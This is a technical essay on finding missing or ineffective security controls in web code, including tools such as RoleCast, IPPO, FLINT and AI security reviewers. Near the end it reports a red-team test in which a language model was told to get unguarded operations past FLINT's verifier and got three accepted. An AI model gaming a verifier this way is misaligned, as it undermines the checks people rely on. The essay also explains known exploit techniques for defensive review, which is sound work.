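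In web applications, a tool also may not know what the checks look like. *RoleCast* (Son, McKinley and Shmatikov, 2011) recognises them by their effect. It starts at each database write and works backwards to the conditional statements that determine whether execution reaches it. It keeps those where one branch soon ends the program and the other continues to the write, because a failed permission check usually ends in an error message or a return to the login page. The variables in these conditions are candidate security variables.

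RoleCast then divides the program by user role, since an administrator's pages need different checks from a customer's. It relies on programmers usually keeping the code for different roles in different files. Within each role, it treats a variable as important if at least half of the paths to a database write include a check on it, and it reports the paths that lack one.

On 11 applications, RoleCast found 13 vulnerabilities and raised 3 false alarms. Without the division into roles, it would have raised 34. It also found four unprotected updates that were relatively harmless, such as changes to counters. Son and colleagues could not measure recall because nobody knew how many flaws the applications contained. The tool ignores database reads, many of which have to be open to everybody, so in the invoice service it would never examine `GET /invoices/{id}`.

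RoleCast found some of the 13 vulnerabilities without using the majority rule, because it also reports any file that writes to the database without checking a single candidate variable. The application JSPblog had three database writes and no condition that resembled a security check, so there was no majority to infer a rule from. RoleCast still found three vulnerabilities there because it in effect applies a rule written in advance, that some check must precede every database write. When Son and colleagues raised the required majority from 50 to 90 percent, the results for most applications did not change. They explain that many of the vulnerable writes had no checks before them or belonged to roles with nothing to compare.

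Later work on operating systems kept the idea of comparison. Lu and colleagues inferred from the Linux kernel's code which variables are critical and what constraints apply to them. Comparison had required many similar pieces of code, but much code has few counterparts or none. *Detecting Missed Security Operations Through Differential Checking of Object-based Similar Paths* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem with a tool called IPPO, which compares pairs of paths that treat the same object in similar ways. IPPO reports a difference if only one of the paths performs a security operation. In the delete route with the draft shortcut, this method would compare the path that has the ownership check with the path that lacks it.

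Liu and colleagues found 161 new bugs this way, 154 of them in the Linux kernel. They submitted patches for all of them, and the maintainers accepted 136. This 84 percent acceptance rate covers only bugs that the researchers considered worth patching, so it doesn't measure what share of IPPO's raw reports were correct. IPPO needs only one good example for comparison, but if both paths omit the check, it finds no difference to report.

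Yang and colleagues' tool, FLINT, does not depend on a majority. A language model first lists the program's endpoints, and FLINT discards any name not found in the code. When the model lists an operation on a stored object, FLINT accepts it as an obligation without further proof, because a mistaken entry can only add an alarm.

An application with 50 unprotected deletions should therefore produce 50 findings, provided the model lists them all. If the model misses a deletion, FLINT has no obligation to verify for it and does not report the flaw. The requirement comes from a general definition of object-level authorization. It suits the invoice service, but an application that deliberately lets all its users edit shared records would have to be treated as an exception.

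### Testing the running program

A tester can look for a missing control without reading any code, by sending a request that the control should stop. For the invoice service, the tests would be:

| Control | What the tester sends | Sign that the control may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | A request for an invoice without a session cookie | The service returns the invoice |
| Object-level authorization | One customer's request for another customer's invoice | The service returns the invoice |
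| Rate limiting | A thousand login attempts in quick succession | The service processes every attempt |
| CSRF protection | A payment request with the session cookie but without the secret token | The payment goes through |
| Security logging | A failed login | None is visible from outside |

Unlike every method that reads code, these tests don't require the tester to recognise the control. An ownership check may be in the route, in the database query or in a separate server in front of the application. Wherever it is, the request fails if the check works and succeeds if somebody has switched it off in the live configuration, even though the source code looks fine.

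The authentication test is the easiest to interpret, because a private invoice should never go to somebody who hasn't logged in. Testing authorization requires at least two accounts and a policy. In *Detecting Insufficient Access Control in Web Applications*, Noseevich and Petukhov (2011) used a form of differential analysis, which compares what different users can do. They name the lack of an explicit specification as one of the main difficulties. If two customers can open the same page, a tester can't tell from the response alone whether it is a leaked invoice or a help page that everyone may read.

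Rate limiting is also easy to test, but the results are harder to interpret. Escape's *Resource Limitation* describes a commercial scanner that sends repeated requests and looks for slower service, quotas or lockouts. If a thousand attempts get through, the service may have no limit, or its limit may be ten thousand. A limit may also count attempts per account, so a test that tries a different account each time will not trigger it. The test does show that a thousand attempts of this kind are possible, which is often reason enough to act.

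The CSRF test has a different weakness. Some sites set their cookies so that browsers won't send them with requests from other sites. A test program that isn't a browser sends the cookie anyway, so the payment goes through and the tester wrongly concludes that the attack would work. To avoid this, the tester can load a hostile page from another site in a real browser and see whether the payment goes through.

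These tests cover only the requests that the tester thinks of sending. A static tool can list a forgotten administration page because the page is in the code, but a tester who starts from the home page may never find a link to it. Tests can also do damage, since a successful test of the delete route deletes an invoice. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) presents a method that runs the production program and its data in a small test environment instead of experimenting on the live service. After a configuration change, the tests list requests that the old version refused and the new one allows, and the reverse. The administrator then decides which of these changes were intended.

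The researchers tried the method on 193 public configurations of widely used web applications and found 168 new vulnerabilities in 72 of them. The old configuration serves as a provisional policy, so the administrator has to review only the differences between it and the new one. If both versions leave a route open, that route does not appear among the differences.

Logging is the exception in the table because it normally doesn't affect the response. A failed login looks the same to the user whether or not the service records it. Some services show customers their recent logins or email them about suspicious ones, which gives an outside tester a little evidence. Otherwise, the tester needs access to the logs, and can then attempt a login under an invented username and search for that name. Without access, somebody has to read the code and check that every required event, such as a failed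 login or a deletion, leads to a logging call.

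## When a control that seems missing is elsewhere or not needed

The main objection to absence checks is that they can raise false alarms even when the tool reads the code correctly. The control may sit outside the code under review, another defence may serve the same purpose, or the route may not need the control. For example, CodeQL's rate-limiting query examines only the JavaScript, so it flags `POST /login` in the Express version of the invoice service even if another server already slows down password guessing.

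### Controls outside the code under review

Suppose the invoice service runs behind nginx, a web server that many sites use as a proxy to receive requests from the internet and pass them on to the application. The operations team keeps the nginx configuration in a separate repository:

```nginx
limit_req_zone $binary_remote_addr zone=login:10m rate=5r/m;

server {
    location = /login {
        limit_req zone=login burst=5;
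        proxy_pass http://invoices;
    }
}
```

For each network address, nginx passes on at most five login requests a minute, holds up to five more in a queue and rejects the rest. So although nothing in the application's repository limits logins, one computer cannot try a million passwords in an afternoon.

In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) tested applications written by two coding agents and found that none limited login attempts. They note that many production systems set this limit in a firewall, a gateway or nginx, so the result shows only that the agents did not add one inside the application. A test of whether the deployed service limits login attempts has to go through its public address, because running the application by itself bypasses any limit set in front of it.

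The limit in the nginx configuration covers only requests that pass through nginx. If the application also accepts connections directly from the internet, an attacker who discovers its address can bypass the limit. Complete mediation therefore requires checking the network paths between machines as well as the branches of a function.

Logging is often partly elsewhere. A web server normally keeps its own record of requests, with lines roughly like this one:

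```text
203.0.113.7 [12/Oct/2026 09:14:02] "DELETE /invoices/812" 204
```

The proxy's log line shows when somebody deleted invoice 812 and from which network address, but not which account they used, because the request identifies the user only by a random session cookie. A failed login leaves a similar line without the attempted username. Reporting "no logging" would therefore be wrong. The accurate finding is "no record of which account deleted an invoice", unless the platform records more than this ordinary log.

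Authentication is more likely to be nearby, in another file of the same program:

```javascript
// app.js
app.use('/invoices', requireLogin, invoiceRoutes);

// invoices.js
invoiceRoutes.delete('/:id', deleteInvoice);
```

The parent router in `app.js` requires a login for everything under `/invoices`. A reviewer who sees only `invoices.js`, perhaps because a pull request (a proposed set of changes) touches no other file, will report that strangers can delete invoices. Reading `app.js` corrects the mistake. But if somebody later attaches the same routes under `/mobile` without `requireLogin`, strangers can delete invoices through that address, even though `/invoices` is still protected. The reviewer therefore has to decide whether the control is missing for each address rather than for each file.

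A reviewer can have the right file and still miss the check. In their evaluation of FLINT, Yang and colleagues also gave a language model the same code excerpts and asked it directly to find object-level authorization flaws. Among endpoints in the same files as known flaws, the model flagged nine that FLINT had cleared. In six, the model had missed a check in the endpoint's declaration or in a service that the endpoint calls. FLINT was wrong about two, and the record for the last was unusable.

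### Other defences against CSRF

CSRF protection has more substitutes than the other controls. *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, a page in MDN's widely used reference for web developers, lists three conditions for an attack. The site must change something in response to a request, identify the user by cookies alone, and use only request parameters that an attacker can predict. A secret token prevents the last condition from being met, but a site is also safe from CSRF if it doesn't meet one of the other two or if it makes the browser block the request.

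The invoice service's delete route is already protected without a token. An HTML form cannot send a `DELETE` request, and if a script on another site tries to, the browser first checks whether the invoice service allows it and blocks the request if not. MDN counts this use of "non-simple" requests among the main defences. The payment route does need protection because it uses `POST`, which a form can send. A tool that flags every state-changing route without a token will raise a false alarm on the delete route. But the delete route loses its protection if the service allows requests from other sites too freely, or if its framework lets a form mark a `POST` request as a deletion.

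The cookie's `SameSite` attribute is another substitute. When it is set to `Lax`, the browser omits the cookie from most requests that other sites trigger, including the hidden payment form. The browser still sends the cookie when the user follows a link, as the programming course *Sessions and authorization* points out, so a `GET` route that changes something remains exposed. The attribute also treats neighbouring subdomains as one site, so a hostile page on `blog.example.com` can still attack `invoices.example.com`.

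A reviewer should look for the `SameSite` attribute in the code and not rely on the browser to supply it. Browser makers tried to make `Lax` the default, but according to *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, the change mostly failed because it broke too many sites, and current browser defaults are not an effective defence. MDN recommends `SameSite` only in addition to one of the main defences.

Fetch Metadata is a set of headers in which the browser describes where a request came from. One of them, `Sec-Fetch-Site`, has the value `cross-site` if another site triggered the request. The invoice service could use it like this:

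```python
@app.before_request
def refuse_other_sites():
    if request.method not in ("GET", "HEAD", "OPTIONS"):
        if request.headers.get("Sec-Fetch-Site") == "cross-site":
            abort(403)
```

This check blocks the hidden payment form, although the code contains no token or mention of CSRF. It has two gaps. It accepts requests from neighbouring subdomains, for which the header's value is `same-site`, and requests without the header, which an older browser might send. Refusing every request without the header would close the second gap but might also block legitimate programs that aren't browsers.

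Experts disagree about whether this is enough by itself. MDN lists it as a main defence, while Weichselbaum's *Protect your resources from web attacks with Fetch Metadata* presents it as an additional layer. Framework developers seem to be moving towards MDN's view. Lock's *Understanding the Fetch Metadata HTTP headers* reports that Microsoft's .NET 11 will use the headers for a simpler form of CSRF protection. A tool that recognises only tokens would then raise false alarms on applications that follow their framework's defaults.

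CSRF doesn't arise if a service identifies users only by a bearer token, a secret sent in a request header that browsers don't attach automatically. But many services also accept a session cookie, and requests that use the cookie are still open to CSRF. If a web page keeps the bearer token where its own scripts can read it, an attacker who gets a script onto the page can steal the token.

### Places that need no control

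Suppose customers can send an invoice to their accountant as a link, which the service handles with the route `GET /shared/{token}`. The token is long and random, but the route checks neither login nor ownership, so anybody who has the link can read the invoice. A reviewer who expects authentication on every invoice route will report a flaw. The reviewer can tell from the code that the token is hard to guess, but not whether the company wants invoices to be available this way.

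A payment provider's notification to the service carries a signature instead of a session cookie, so it needs neither a login nor CSRF protection, provided the service verifies the signature.

A language model will often handle these exceptions correctly, but Yang and colleagues describe a serious mistake. In a commerce platform, staff who manage customers can update customers' details. FLINT flagged the lack of a check on the particular account, and the model classified that check as unnecessary because the route already required permission to manage customers. But the route looks up the account among all users, including administrators, so a staff member can change an administrator's email address, reset the password and take over the account.

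### How AI reviewers treat absence findings

Some makers of AI reviewers try to prevent these false alarms by telling the reviewer not to report certain absences. OpenAI's *Security Best Practices* is a set of instructions that the coding agent Codex can load before a review. It discourages reports of missing TLS, which encrypts traffic between browser and server, because a proxy outside the project may provide it. OpenAI also advises against recommending HSTS, a setting that makes browsers use only encrypted connections, because even when HSTS is missing, a mistake in adding it can lock users out.

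Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* introduced a review command for the company's coding agent that looks for flaws including those in authentication and authorization. The published rules of the related open-source tool, claude-code-security-review, reportedly exclude missing rate limits and missing audit logs from what the model should report.

An exclusion like this doesn't show that the excluded findings are false. Suppose a tool reviews 100 services with no login limit in their code, and 60 of them have one in a gateway. If the tool reports all 100, it describes the code correctly each time, but only 40 of the services actually lack a limit. If it reports none, it spares developers 60 false alarms but fails to warn 40 teams that an attacker can guess passwords without limit. The tool's measured precision will probably improve, but its recall for this flaw will fall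 to zero.

Unlike excluding rate limits, which is partly a response to uncertainty about where the control is, excluding audit logs is mainly a decision about what is worth a developer's time. A report of a missing log is often correct, since a platform's log rarely records which account did what. But a missing log gives an attacker nothing to exploit, so a tool that looks for exploitable flaws will treat the report as noise. A company that has to reconstruct a break-in would probably still want to know about it.

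AWS leaves more of that decision to each project. AWS's *Review code security findings in GitHub pull requests* describes a file, `filtering.md`, where a team can give AWS Security Agent up to 20 short hints about the system. After its first analysis, the agent uses the hints to drop findings that don't apply. For the invoice service, one hint could be that nginx limits login attempts. The agent reads the file from the main branch, so the author of a pull request shouldn't be able to suppress findings about it by adding a hint in the same request.

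In Anthropic's and OpenAI's repository scanners, the model drafts a threat model from the code and the team corrects it. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* includes an example stating that an internal service handles identity checks, which a reviewer needs to know before reporting missing authentication. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, a threat model written from the code can miss how a company deploys the code, so someone who knows the deployment has to add that information.

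When a team dismisses a finding in Claude Security, it can record whether the finding was a false positive or an accepted risk. For a missing login limit, "false positive" would mean that the gateway has a limit, and "accepted risk" would mean that there is no limit anywhere and the company accepts that. Dismissed findings don't come back in later scans. This is convenient, but if the company later moves the service to a host without the gateway, the old dismissal hides a real flaw.

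OpenAI also measures wrong findings separately from exaggerated ones. In *Codex Security now in research preview*, the company claims to have cut false positives by more than 50 percent and findings with exaggerated severity by more than 90 percent. These are the company's own figures, but the distinction is useful because knowing the code better helps reduce false positives, while judging severity benefits from knowing the business.

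### What FLINT reported on five applications

Yang and colleagues ran FLINT on five whole applications with 786 request handlers, and 385 (49 percent) received at least one definite finding. No team would read all of those, so FLINT sorts them into tiers. The top tier had 42 handlers, and the researchers read the 24 entries where the language model's output acknowledged the flaw and described an attack.

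| Researchers' judgement | Entries |
|---|---|
| Real or plausible | 8 |
| Low impact | 7 |
| Not a finding | 9 |

The low-impact group included routes that reveal only whether a record exists. The tool's precision was 63 percent (15 of 24 alarms) if these count as correct, but 33 percent if they count as noise.

Of the nine entries that were not findings, five concerned behaviour that the developers intended, and one was an endpoint that the documentation describes as public. In two more, FLINT applied a permission requirement that the application doesn't have. So FLINT used the wrong requirement in at least eight of the nine. The language model on its own made a different kind of error, mostly overlooking checks that were there. Tracing the code more thoroughly can prevent overlooked checks, but only a better statement of policy can correct wrong requirements.

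The lower tiers held many more exceptions. In tier C, where the model had dismissed the objection as unnecessary, one application's public read endpoints made up 111 of 156 entries. Deleting the whole tier would be a mistake, because it also contained the administrator takeover in the commerce platform. Reading only the top tier would miss two of the five vulnerabilities already known in these applications. Those two were in tier B, which held findings where the model had defended the code and the verifier had rejected the defence.

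These figures come from one small sample that the tool's designers judged themselves. They cover only object-level authorization and count missing and insufficient checks together.

### How far to trust an absence verdict, by control

A reviewer can reliably conclude that a control is missing only if they can see every place it could be, recognise every form it could take, and know that it is required. With only the repository, a reviewer can meet these three conditions much more often for some of the five controls than for others.

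| Control | Where it may be | Visibility in the repository | What makes it unnecessary | Trust in "missing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Route, parent router, framework settings, login proxy | Usually good | The route is public, or a signature identifies the sender | High, given a list of public routes |
| Object-level authorization | Route, shared function, query, database rule | Good, but in many forms | Users share the records, or a secret link grants access | Moderate without a policy, high with one |
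| Rate limiting | Middleware, proxy, gateway, firewall | Often poor | The work is cheap and there is nothing to guess | Low from code, higher from a test of the live service |
| Security logging | Application code, framework, web server, platform | Partial | The event would not help an investigation | Low for "no logging", fairly high for a specific event |
| CSRF protection | Middleware, cookie settings, header check, proxy | Usually good | The route changes nothing, or cookies don't identify the user | High if the reviewer knows the alternatives |

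The ratings are judgements, since nobody seems to have measured all five controls side by side. Authentication comes closest to meeting the three conditions. It takes few forms, most of them visible in the routing, and a team can list the public routes in an afternoon. The main exception is a company that puts a login proxy in front of its internal applications, but one line in a threat model is enough to document that. CSRF protection comes next, because almost all the evidence is in the repository, although reviewers can find it hard to recognise.

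With object-level authorization, a reviewer can usually see where a check would be but doesn't know whether one is required, as FLINT's false alarms show. A short policy therefore helps more than a better search. If the reviewer knows that invoices belong to customers and that only the owner may access them, a delete route with no ownership check anywhere on its path is almost certainly a flaw.

Rate limiting is so often applied somewhere the reviewer can't see that "missing" should normally mean "missing from this repository". The reviewer can ask the team whether the gateway limits requests, or test the limit through the public address. For logging, the reviewer should name the event and the details the record must contain, because the platform can't log an account name it never receives.

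## How to judge a control that is present

A reviewer who finds an ownership check on the delete route still has to work out whether it stops unauthorized users. This is hard to judge in one step, but much of it can be broken down into narrower questions about particular lines and values.

### Four conditions for an authorization check

For object-level authorization, those questions come from four conditions set by Yang and colleagues: whether the check acts for the logged-in user, concerns the right record, ends the request if it fails, and is strong enough. Each fragment below replaces the ownership check in the delete route and breaks one of these conditions. The next line then deletes invoice `id` unconditionally.

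```python
# The client chooses the user
if get_invoice(id).owner_id != int(request.args["user_id"]):
    abort(404)

# The check concerns a different invoice
if get_invoice(int(request.args["invoice"])).owner_id != user.id:
    abort(404)

# A failed check does not end the request
if get_invoice(id).owner_id != user.id:
    log.warning("user %s does not own invoice %s", user.id, id)

# Permission to read guards a deletion
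if not can_read(user, id):
    abort(404)
```

If an ownership check takes the user ID from the request, a customer who knows that invoice 812 belongs to user 57 can delete it by sending `DELETE /invoices/812?user_id=57`. The check correctly compares the invoice's owner with that ID, but the ID may not belong to the person who is logged in. If the check reads the invoice ID from a separate parameter, a customer who owns invoice 811 can send `DELETE /invoices/812?invoice=811`. The service confirms that the customer owns invoice 811 and then deletes 812.

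The fragment with the warning detects the unauthorized user and logs a warning, but still deletes the invoice. The `can_read` check becomes a problem once customers can share invoices with an accountant, who should be able to read but not delete them.

The check also has to come before the operation takes effect. A deletion takes effect at once, so the route must check before running it. A route may fetch an invoice before checking that the user owns it, though, because a read takes effect only when the data leave the service.

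### A permission test that approves everyone

The business-intelligence platform whose users could delete each other's access tokens had a check that looks right on almost every count. Translated into Python and simplified, the code is:

```python
def delete_token(caller, token_id):
    record = {"organization": caller.organization,
              "owner": caller.user_id,
              "token": token_id}
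    if not may(caller, "delete", record):
        raise Forbidden()
    db.execute("DELETE FROM tokens WHERE id = ?", [token_id])
```

The function calls the platform's usual permission library, names the right action and type of record, and stops if permission is denied. But it gives the library a token description that it builds itself, with the caller filled in as the owner, instead of reading the stored token. If the library allows users to delete their own tokens, it will therefore approve every request. The database then deletes the token with the requested identifier, whoever owns it.

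Supplying the real owner would not have been enough to fix this under the platform's default settings, because the default rule that lets users manage tokens does not check ownership. A neighbouring route, which renews tokens, avoids both problems by searching only the caller's own tokens.

Any logged-in user who learned a token's identifier could therefore disable the token and break every script and automated job that relied on it. The query also did not restrict the deletion to the caller's organization, so a user at one of the platform's corporate customers could disable another customer's tokens.

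Yang and colleagues gave the code to the language model that FLINT uses and asked it to find authorization flaws. It reported none. When they asked whether anything restricted the deletion, it cited the permission test. Two coding agents running the same model found the flaw when they could read the whole repository, so language models can find it.

### Which conditions fail in practice

The researchers sorted their 112 previously unknown flaws by the condition that each one broke:

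| Fault | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The check concerns the wrong object | 41 |
| There is no check | 40 |
| The client chooses the user | 12 |
| A failed check does not stop the operation | 9 |
| The permission is too weak | 5 |
| The check covers only some of the records in a request | 4 |
| The client can set a record's owner | 1 |

A search for routes with no check at all would find at most 40 of these 112 routes, or 36 percent, because the other 72 contain something the search would count as a check.

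That percentage is not a reliable estimate for web applications generally. FLINT's designers built it to test whether checks work, so it may find more broken checks than another tool would. The ratio is also different in their own data on 75 confirmed flaws for which they had located the abused operation. Of these, 43 had no check beyond authentication and 32 had a check that left the operation open. A search for missing checks would therefore find more than half of these flaws.

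As with the permission-only delete route, most of the 41 checks on the wrong object would count as missing controls if the requirement were more specific. But a tool can apply such a requirement only if it can tell which record a check concerns, so it would have to judge the check as part of recognising it.

### Checks that rely on what the caller claims

Many weak checks fail because they trust information that the caller supplies. Deng and colleagues collected 10,950 access-control checks from apps that ten Android vendors preinstall on their phones. They classified 2,347 of them, or 21 percent, as relying on something that does not establish the caller's authority. The most common types in their catalogue were:

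| What the check relies on | Checks | Why this is weak |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the calling app's package | 1,139 | Some checks accept partial matches, and an attacker can use an approved name if that app isn't installed |
| A parameter in the request's address | 439 | The caller writes it |
| A value in the caller's message | 200 | The caller writes it |
| The Android version an app targets | 142 | It describes compatibility |
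| The build type of the phone's software | 105 | It describes the phone, whoever is calling |
| A fixed secret inside the app | 57 | Anybody can extract it from the app |

The remaining 8,603 checks used stronger evidence. Android gives each app a numeric ID and reports it to the app that receives a request, so the caller can't simply choose another one. An app can also check the cryptographic signature of the caller's developer, or require the caller to hold a permission that matches the data.

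One messaging app, installed on hundreds of millions of devices, let any other app alter stored text messages because it required a permission to read them but not to write them. Its update function had a check meant to stop ordinary callers from changing three fields used for synchronisation. The check treated any request with the parameter `caller_is_syncadapter=true` as coming from the synchronisation service, but any app can add that parameter. An app that changed only the text of a message would not trigger the check, so the function had an insufficient control on three fields and no control on the others.

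A voice assistant from another vendor compared the caller's real package name with a name the caller supplied, so any app could pass the check by giving its own name. If the app also included one fixed value in its request, it could send the assistant instructions, including commands to control a vehicle or send messages.

A third vendor's game assistant required a permission, but Android automatically grants that kind of permission to every app that requests it. The only other barrier was a pair of fixed strings that an attacker could read in the app's code. With those strings, another app could record that the user had accepted a privacy agreement.

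The tool reported 819 vulnerable paths. The figure of 2,347 is not a count of vulnerabilities, because a weak check does no harm if a stronger one guards the same path. A language model also did the classification, so it may contain errors. Reviewers can reuse the catalogue's test on other systems by asking, for each value in a check, who could have set it.

### Weak rate limits, CSRF tokens and logs

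A rate limiter has to tell clients apart before it can count their requests. Behind a proxy such as nginx this is awkward, because every connection reaches the application from the proxy's address. Proxies therefore pass the client's address along in a header, usually `X-Forwarded-For`, and the invoice service might use it like this:

```python
def client_key():
    return request.headers.get("X-Forwarded-For", request.remote_addr)
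```

If a rate limiter identifies clients by an address in a request header, clients can send a false address. When the limit is five login attempts a minute for each address, an attacker who invents a new address for every request never reaches it.

This mistake occurs in widely available software. *CVE-2025-59152* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes it in version 2.17.0 of Litestar, a Python web framework. Litestar's built-in rate limiter trusted the header unconditionally, so each forged address got a separate allowance. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24000* (2026) describes the same fault in Fleet, a program for managing computers, which trusted three such headers. Both had a rate limiter, so checking only for its presence would have missed the fault.

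The `client_key()` function works if the application accepts connections only from the proxy and the proxy replaces whatever the client put in the header. A reviewer therefore can't judge the limiter from the application's code alone, just as they couldn't tell from that code whether a limiter was missing.

Even when the addresses are genuine, the reviewer has to decide which attack the limit should stop. An attacker who controls 1,000 computers still gets 5,000 guesses a minute, or 7.2 million a day. A second limit on attempts per account would protect any one customer from most of those guesses, but it would not stop the attacker from trying one common password on each of many accounts.

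CSRF tokens have a shorter list of typical faults. PortSwigger's *Bypassing CSRF token validation*, part of a security company's training material, describes several, and this version of the payment route's check has two of them:

```python
token = request.form.get("csrf_token")
if token and token not in issued_tokens:
    abort(403)
```

If the request contains no token, the condition is false and the payment goes through. The hostile page only has to leave the field out. The check also accepts any token that the service has issued to anybody. An attacker can open an account, copy a valid token from it and put that token into the hidden form. To fix both faults, the service has to reject a request without a token and compare the token with the one stored for the current session:

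```python
if not token or token != session["csrf_token"]:
    abort(403)
```

PortSwigger also describes sites that validate the token on `POST` requests but not when the same request is sent as a `GET`. A tester can try all three bypasses in a few minutes, but if all three fail, the tester has ruled out only those three mistakes.

With logs, the reviewer has to check what each entry contains and when the program writes it. Suppose the delete route ends with `log.info("invoice deleted")`. The entry has a time but neither the account nor the invoice number. `abort` ends a refused request before it reaches this line, so a customer who tries 10,000 invoice numbers and is refused each time leaves no entry in this log. The access-token platform had a milder problem. It logged the deletion for the attacker's account, but under a generic event, so an investigator might not be able to tell whose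 token was deleted.

A reviewer can judge a log by first writing down what an investigator would need to find out, such as who deleted invoice 812 and which other invoices that account tried to open. The reviewer can then stage the incident on a test system and try to reconstruct it from the log.

### When the framework skips the check

Sometimes the application's check is correct but the framework doesn't run it. Next.js, a framework for building web applications, lets programmers put authorization checks in middleware that runs before the routes. In March 2025 its developers disclosed that an outsider could make the framework skip the middleware. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-29927* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 9.1 out of 10 and lists fixes for four major versions.

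According to the advisory that Openwall (2025) published, the cause was a header that Next.js used to prevent infinite loops. Middleware can trigger further requests inside the application, which might trigger the middleware again. Next.js marked these internal requests with the header to prevent a loop, but it also accepted the header on requests from outside, so a client could send it and pass for an internal request that had already been through the middleware.

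A reviewer reading an affected application would have found a correct check in the recommended place. A test without a login cookie would have confirmed that the check worked, because the service refused ordinary requests. The bypass required a value that nobody reading the application's code or documentation would have had a reason to try. This is the same kind of mistake as the forged synchronisation flag in the messaging app, but it was in code that thousands of programmers relied on and few of them read.

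Even the Next.js team had trouble judging which versions the middleware bypass affected. According to *Postmortem on Next.js Middleware bypass* (2025), by Vercel, the company behind Next.js, the first report on February 27 described the flaw only in old versions, so the team gave it a lower priority. Two days later, the researchers reported that it also affected more recent versions.

### How FLINT verifies a check

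FLINT's verifier automates much of what a careful reviewer does with the four conditions. For each endpoint, it starts from the language model's list of operations and checks, which Yang and colleagues call a *certificate*. The certificate must include a quote of the relevant line for each check, but no verdict on whether the endpoint is safe.

Judging a control begins with confirming that the quoted line exists and has the form given in the model's output, such as a comparison, a restricted query or a call to a permission function. The next step is to trace every value in that line back through the program to its origin, which may be the logged-in caller, the client's request, a stored record or a constant. An ownership comparison counts only if one side comes from the caller and the other from the record that the operation affects.

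This step catches the fragment that read `user_id` from the address, since that value comes from the client. It also catches the access-token flaw, because the description passed to the permission test contained only values from the caller or the client, and none from the stored token.

Next, the verifier looks at what happens when the check fails. The program must end the request, or, if the check is part of a query, the query must exclude other people's rows. The fragment that only wrote a warning does not meet this requirement.

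Checks that pass contribute a level of authority: 0 for none, 1 for reading, 2 for writing and 3 for full control. A deletion needs at least 2. A valid ownership comparison gives 3, but a permission function whose name mentions only reading gives 1, so `can_read` is too weak for the delete route. Where two branches of the program meet, the verifier keeps the lower level. In the delete route with the draft shortcut, the ordinary branch has a valid ownership check and the draft branch has none, so the authority at the deletion is

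min(3, 0) = 0,

which is less than 2, and FLINT reports a flaw.

The same reasoning applies to alternatives within one condition. If a route allows a deletion when the user owns the invoice *or* the request contains `force=1`, the ownership check provides no protection, because any client can add `force=1`. If the second alternative is instead that the user is an administrator, the ownership check still restricts everyone else, because a client can't become an administrator by editing the request.

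Some checks remain undecided. Suppose the route calls `prepare(user, id)`, a library function whose code FLINT can't access and whose name doesn't suggest authorization. It may or may not stop strangers. FLINT therefore calculates the authority twice. The low estimate counts only verified checks, and the high estimate also counts the undecided ones at the level the model assigned.

| Low estimate | High estimate | Verdict on a deletion, which needs 2 |
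|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Cleared |
| 0 | 0 | Flaw |
| 0 | 3 | Lead, for somebody to investigate |

When an operation is not cleared, FLINT fetches any missing code and sends its objections to the model. The model can describe an attack, argue that no check is necessary, request more code, or defend the endpoint by citing another check. A defence must pass the same verification as the original claims. For the access token, the model defended the deletion by citing the permission test, and the verifier rejected that defence.

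That rejection depended on one rule, which rejects a record built from the caller's own identity. When Yang and colleagues switched the rule off, FLINT accepted the defence and cleared the deletion. The verifier is strict, but it can detect a deceptive check only if its rules cover that form of deception.

Yang and colleagues tested this by giving the verifier 2,926 false claims about real lines of code. None led it to accept an operation known to be unguarded. They also instructed a language model to get as many operations accepted as it could. Its first attempt, made before they strengthened the verifier, got three of 34 known vulnerabilities accepted. They wrote a new rule for each gap these attempts exposed, but later attempts still found a few more, including one in a version they had considered final. The finished verifier accepts none of the known unguarded operations, though the researchers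 acknowledge that further attempts may find more gaps.

Each of the five assumptions behind FLINT's guarantee could also fail in the invoice service:

| What FLINT assumes | How this could fail |
|---|---|
| A call leads to the function that the tool identified | Two functions are both called `check_owner`, and the program runs the other one |
| The expression for the caller means the logged-in user | `current_user()` accepts a forged session cookie |
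| An accepted permission function decides about this record | A library's `may_delete(user, invoice)` considers only the user's subscription |
| A restricted query gives the level of access that the model stated | The query includes invoices that the user may only read |
| Checks attached to a route run before its handler | The framework skips them, as Next.js did |

The model can also fail to list an operation, though this gap appears to be small. In the five whole applications, FLINT cleared 335 handlers, and a later check found that 10 of them might contain an operation no certificate mentioned.

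Whether a permission is strong enough is the hardest of the four conditions to verify, because it depends most on the policy. An application may treat viewing a project and viewing its passwords as different privileges, although both are reads. FLINT asks the language model this question three times and takes the majority answer. It also compares neighbouring endpoints. In a plugin for the messaging platform Mattermost, users had to own a comment to edit or delete it, but not to restore it after deletion. FLINT found this flaw because the neighbouring endpoints had the stronger check.

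### Policies that a solver can check

The alternative is to take the rules out of the program and write them in a language simple enough for a computer to analyse completely. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is designed for this. The invoice service's policy would need two statements:

```text
permit (
    principal,
    action in [Action::"read", Action::"pay", Action::"delete"],
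    resource
) when { principal == resource.owner };

forbid (principal, action, resource)
when { principal.suspended };
```

The *principal* is the user and the *resource* is the invoice. Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` statement applies and no `forbid` statement does. So for a user *p* and an invoice *r*, the policy allows a deletion when

*p* = owner(*r*) and *p* is not suspended.

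Suppose a rule lets customer *p* delete invoice *r* only if *p* = owner(*r*). To check that nobody can delete another customer's invoice, an analysis tool adds the condition *p* ≠ owner(*r*) and gives both conditions to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a set of logical conditions true or proves that there are none. Here there are none, because *p* can't be both equal and unequal to the owner. The proof covers every customer and every invoice, including those that don't exist yet.

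Now suppose a programmer adds the draft shortcut to the policy:

```text
permit (principal, action == Action::"delete", resource)
when { resource.status == "draft" };
```

The solver finds a solution, such as a customer called Alice and a draft that belongs to Bob. The tool reports this as a counterexample, so the programmer can see what went wrong without having thought of the case in advance.

This is consistent with Rice's theorem, which concerns languages that can express any program. Cedar has no loops and can't run arbitrary code. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes how Cedar policies translate into a restricted type of formula for which a solver can, in principle, always reach an answer. On eight example applications, the analysis queries took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve, and they revealed possible mistakes in three.

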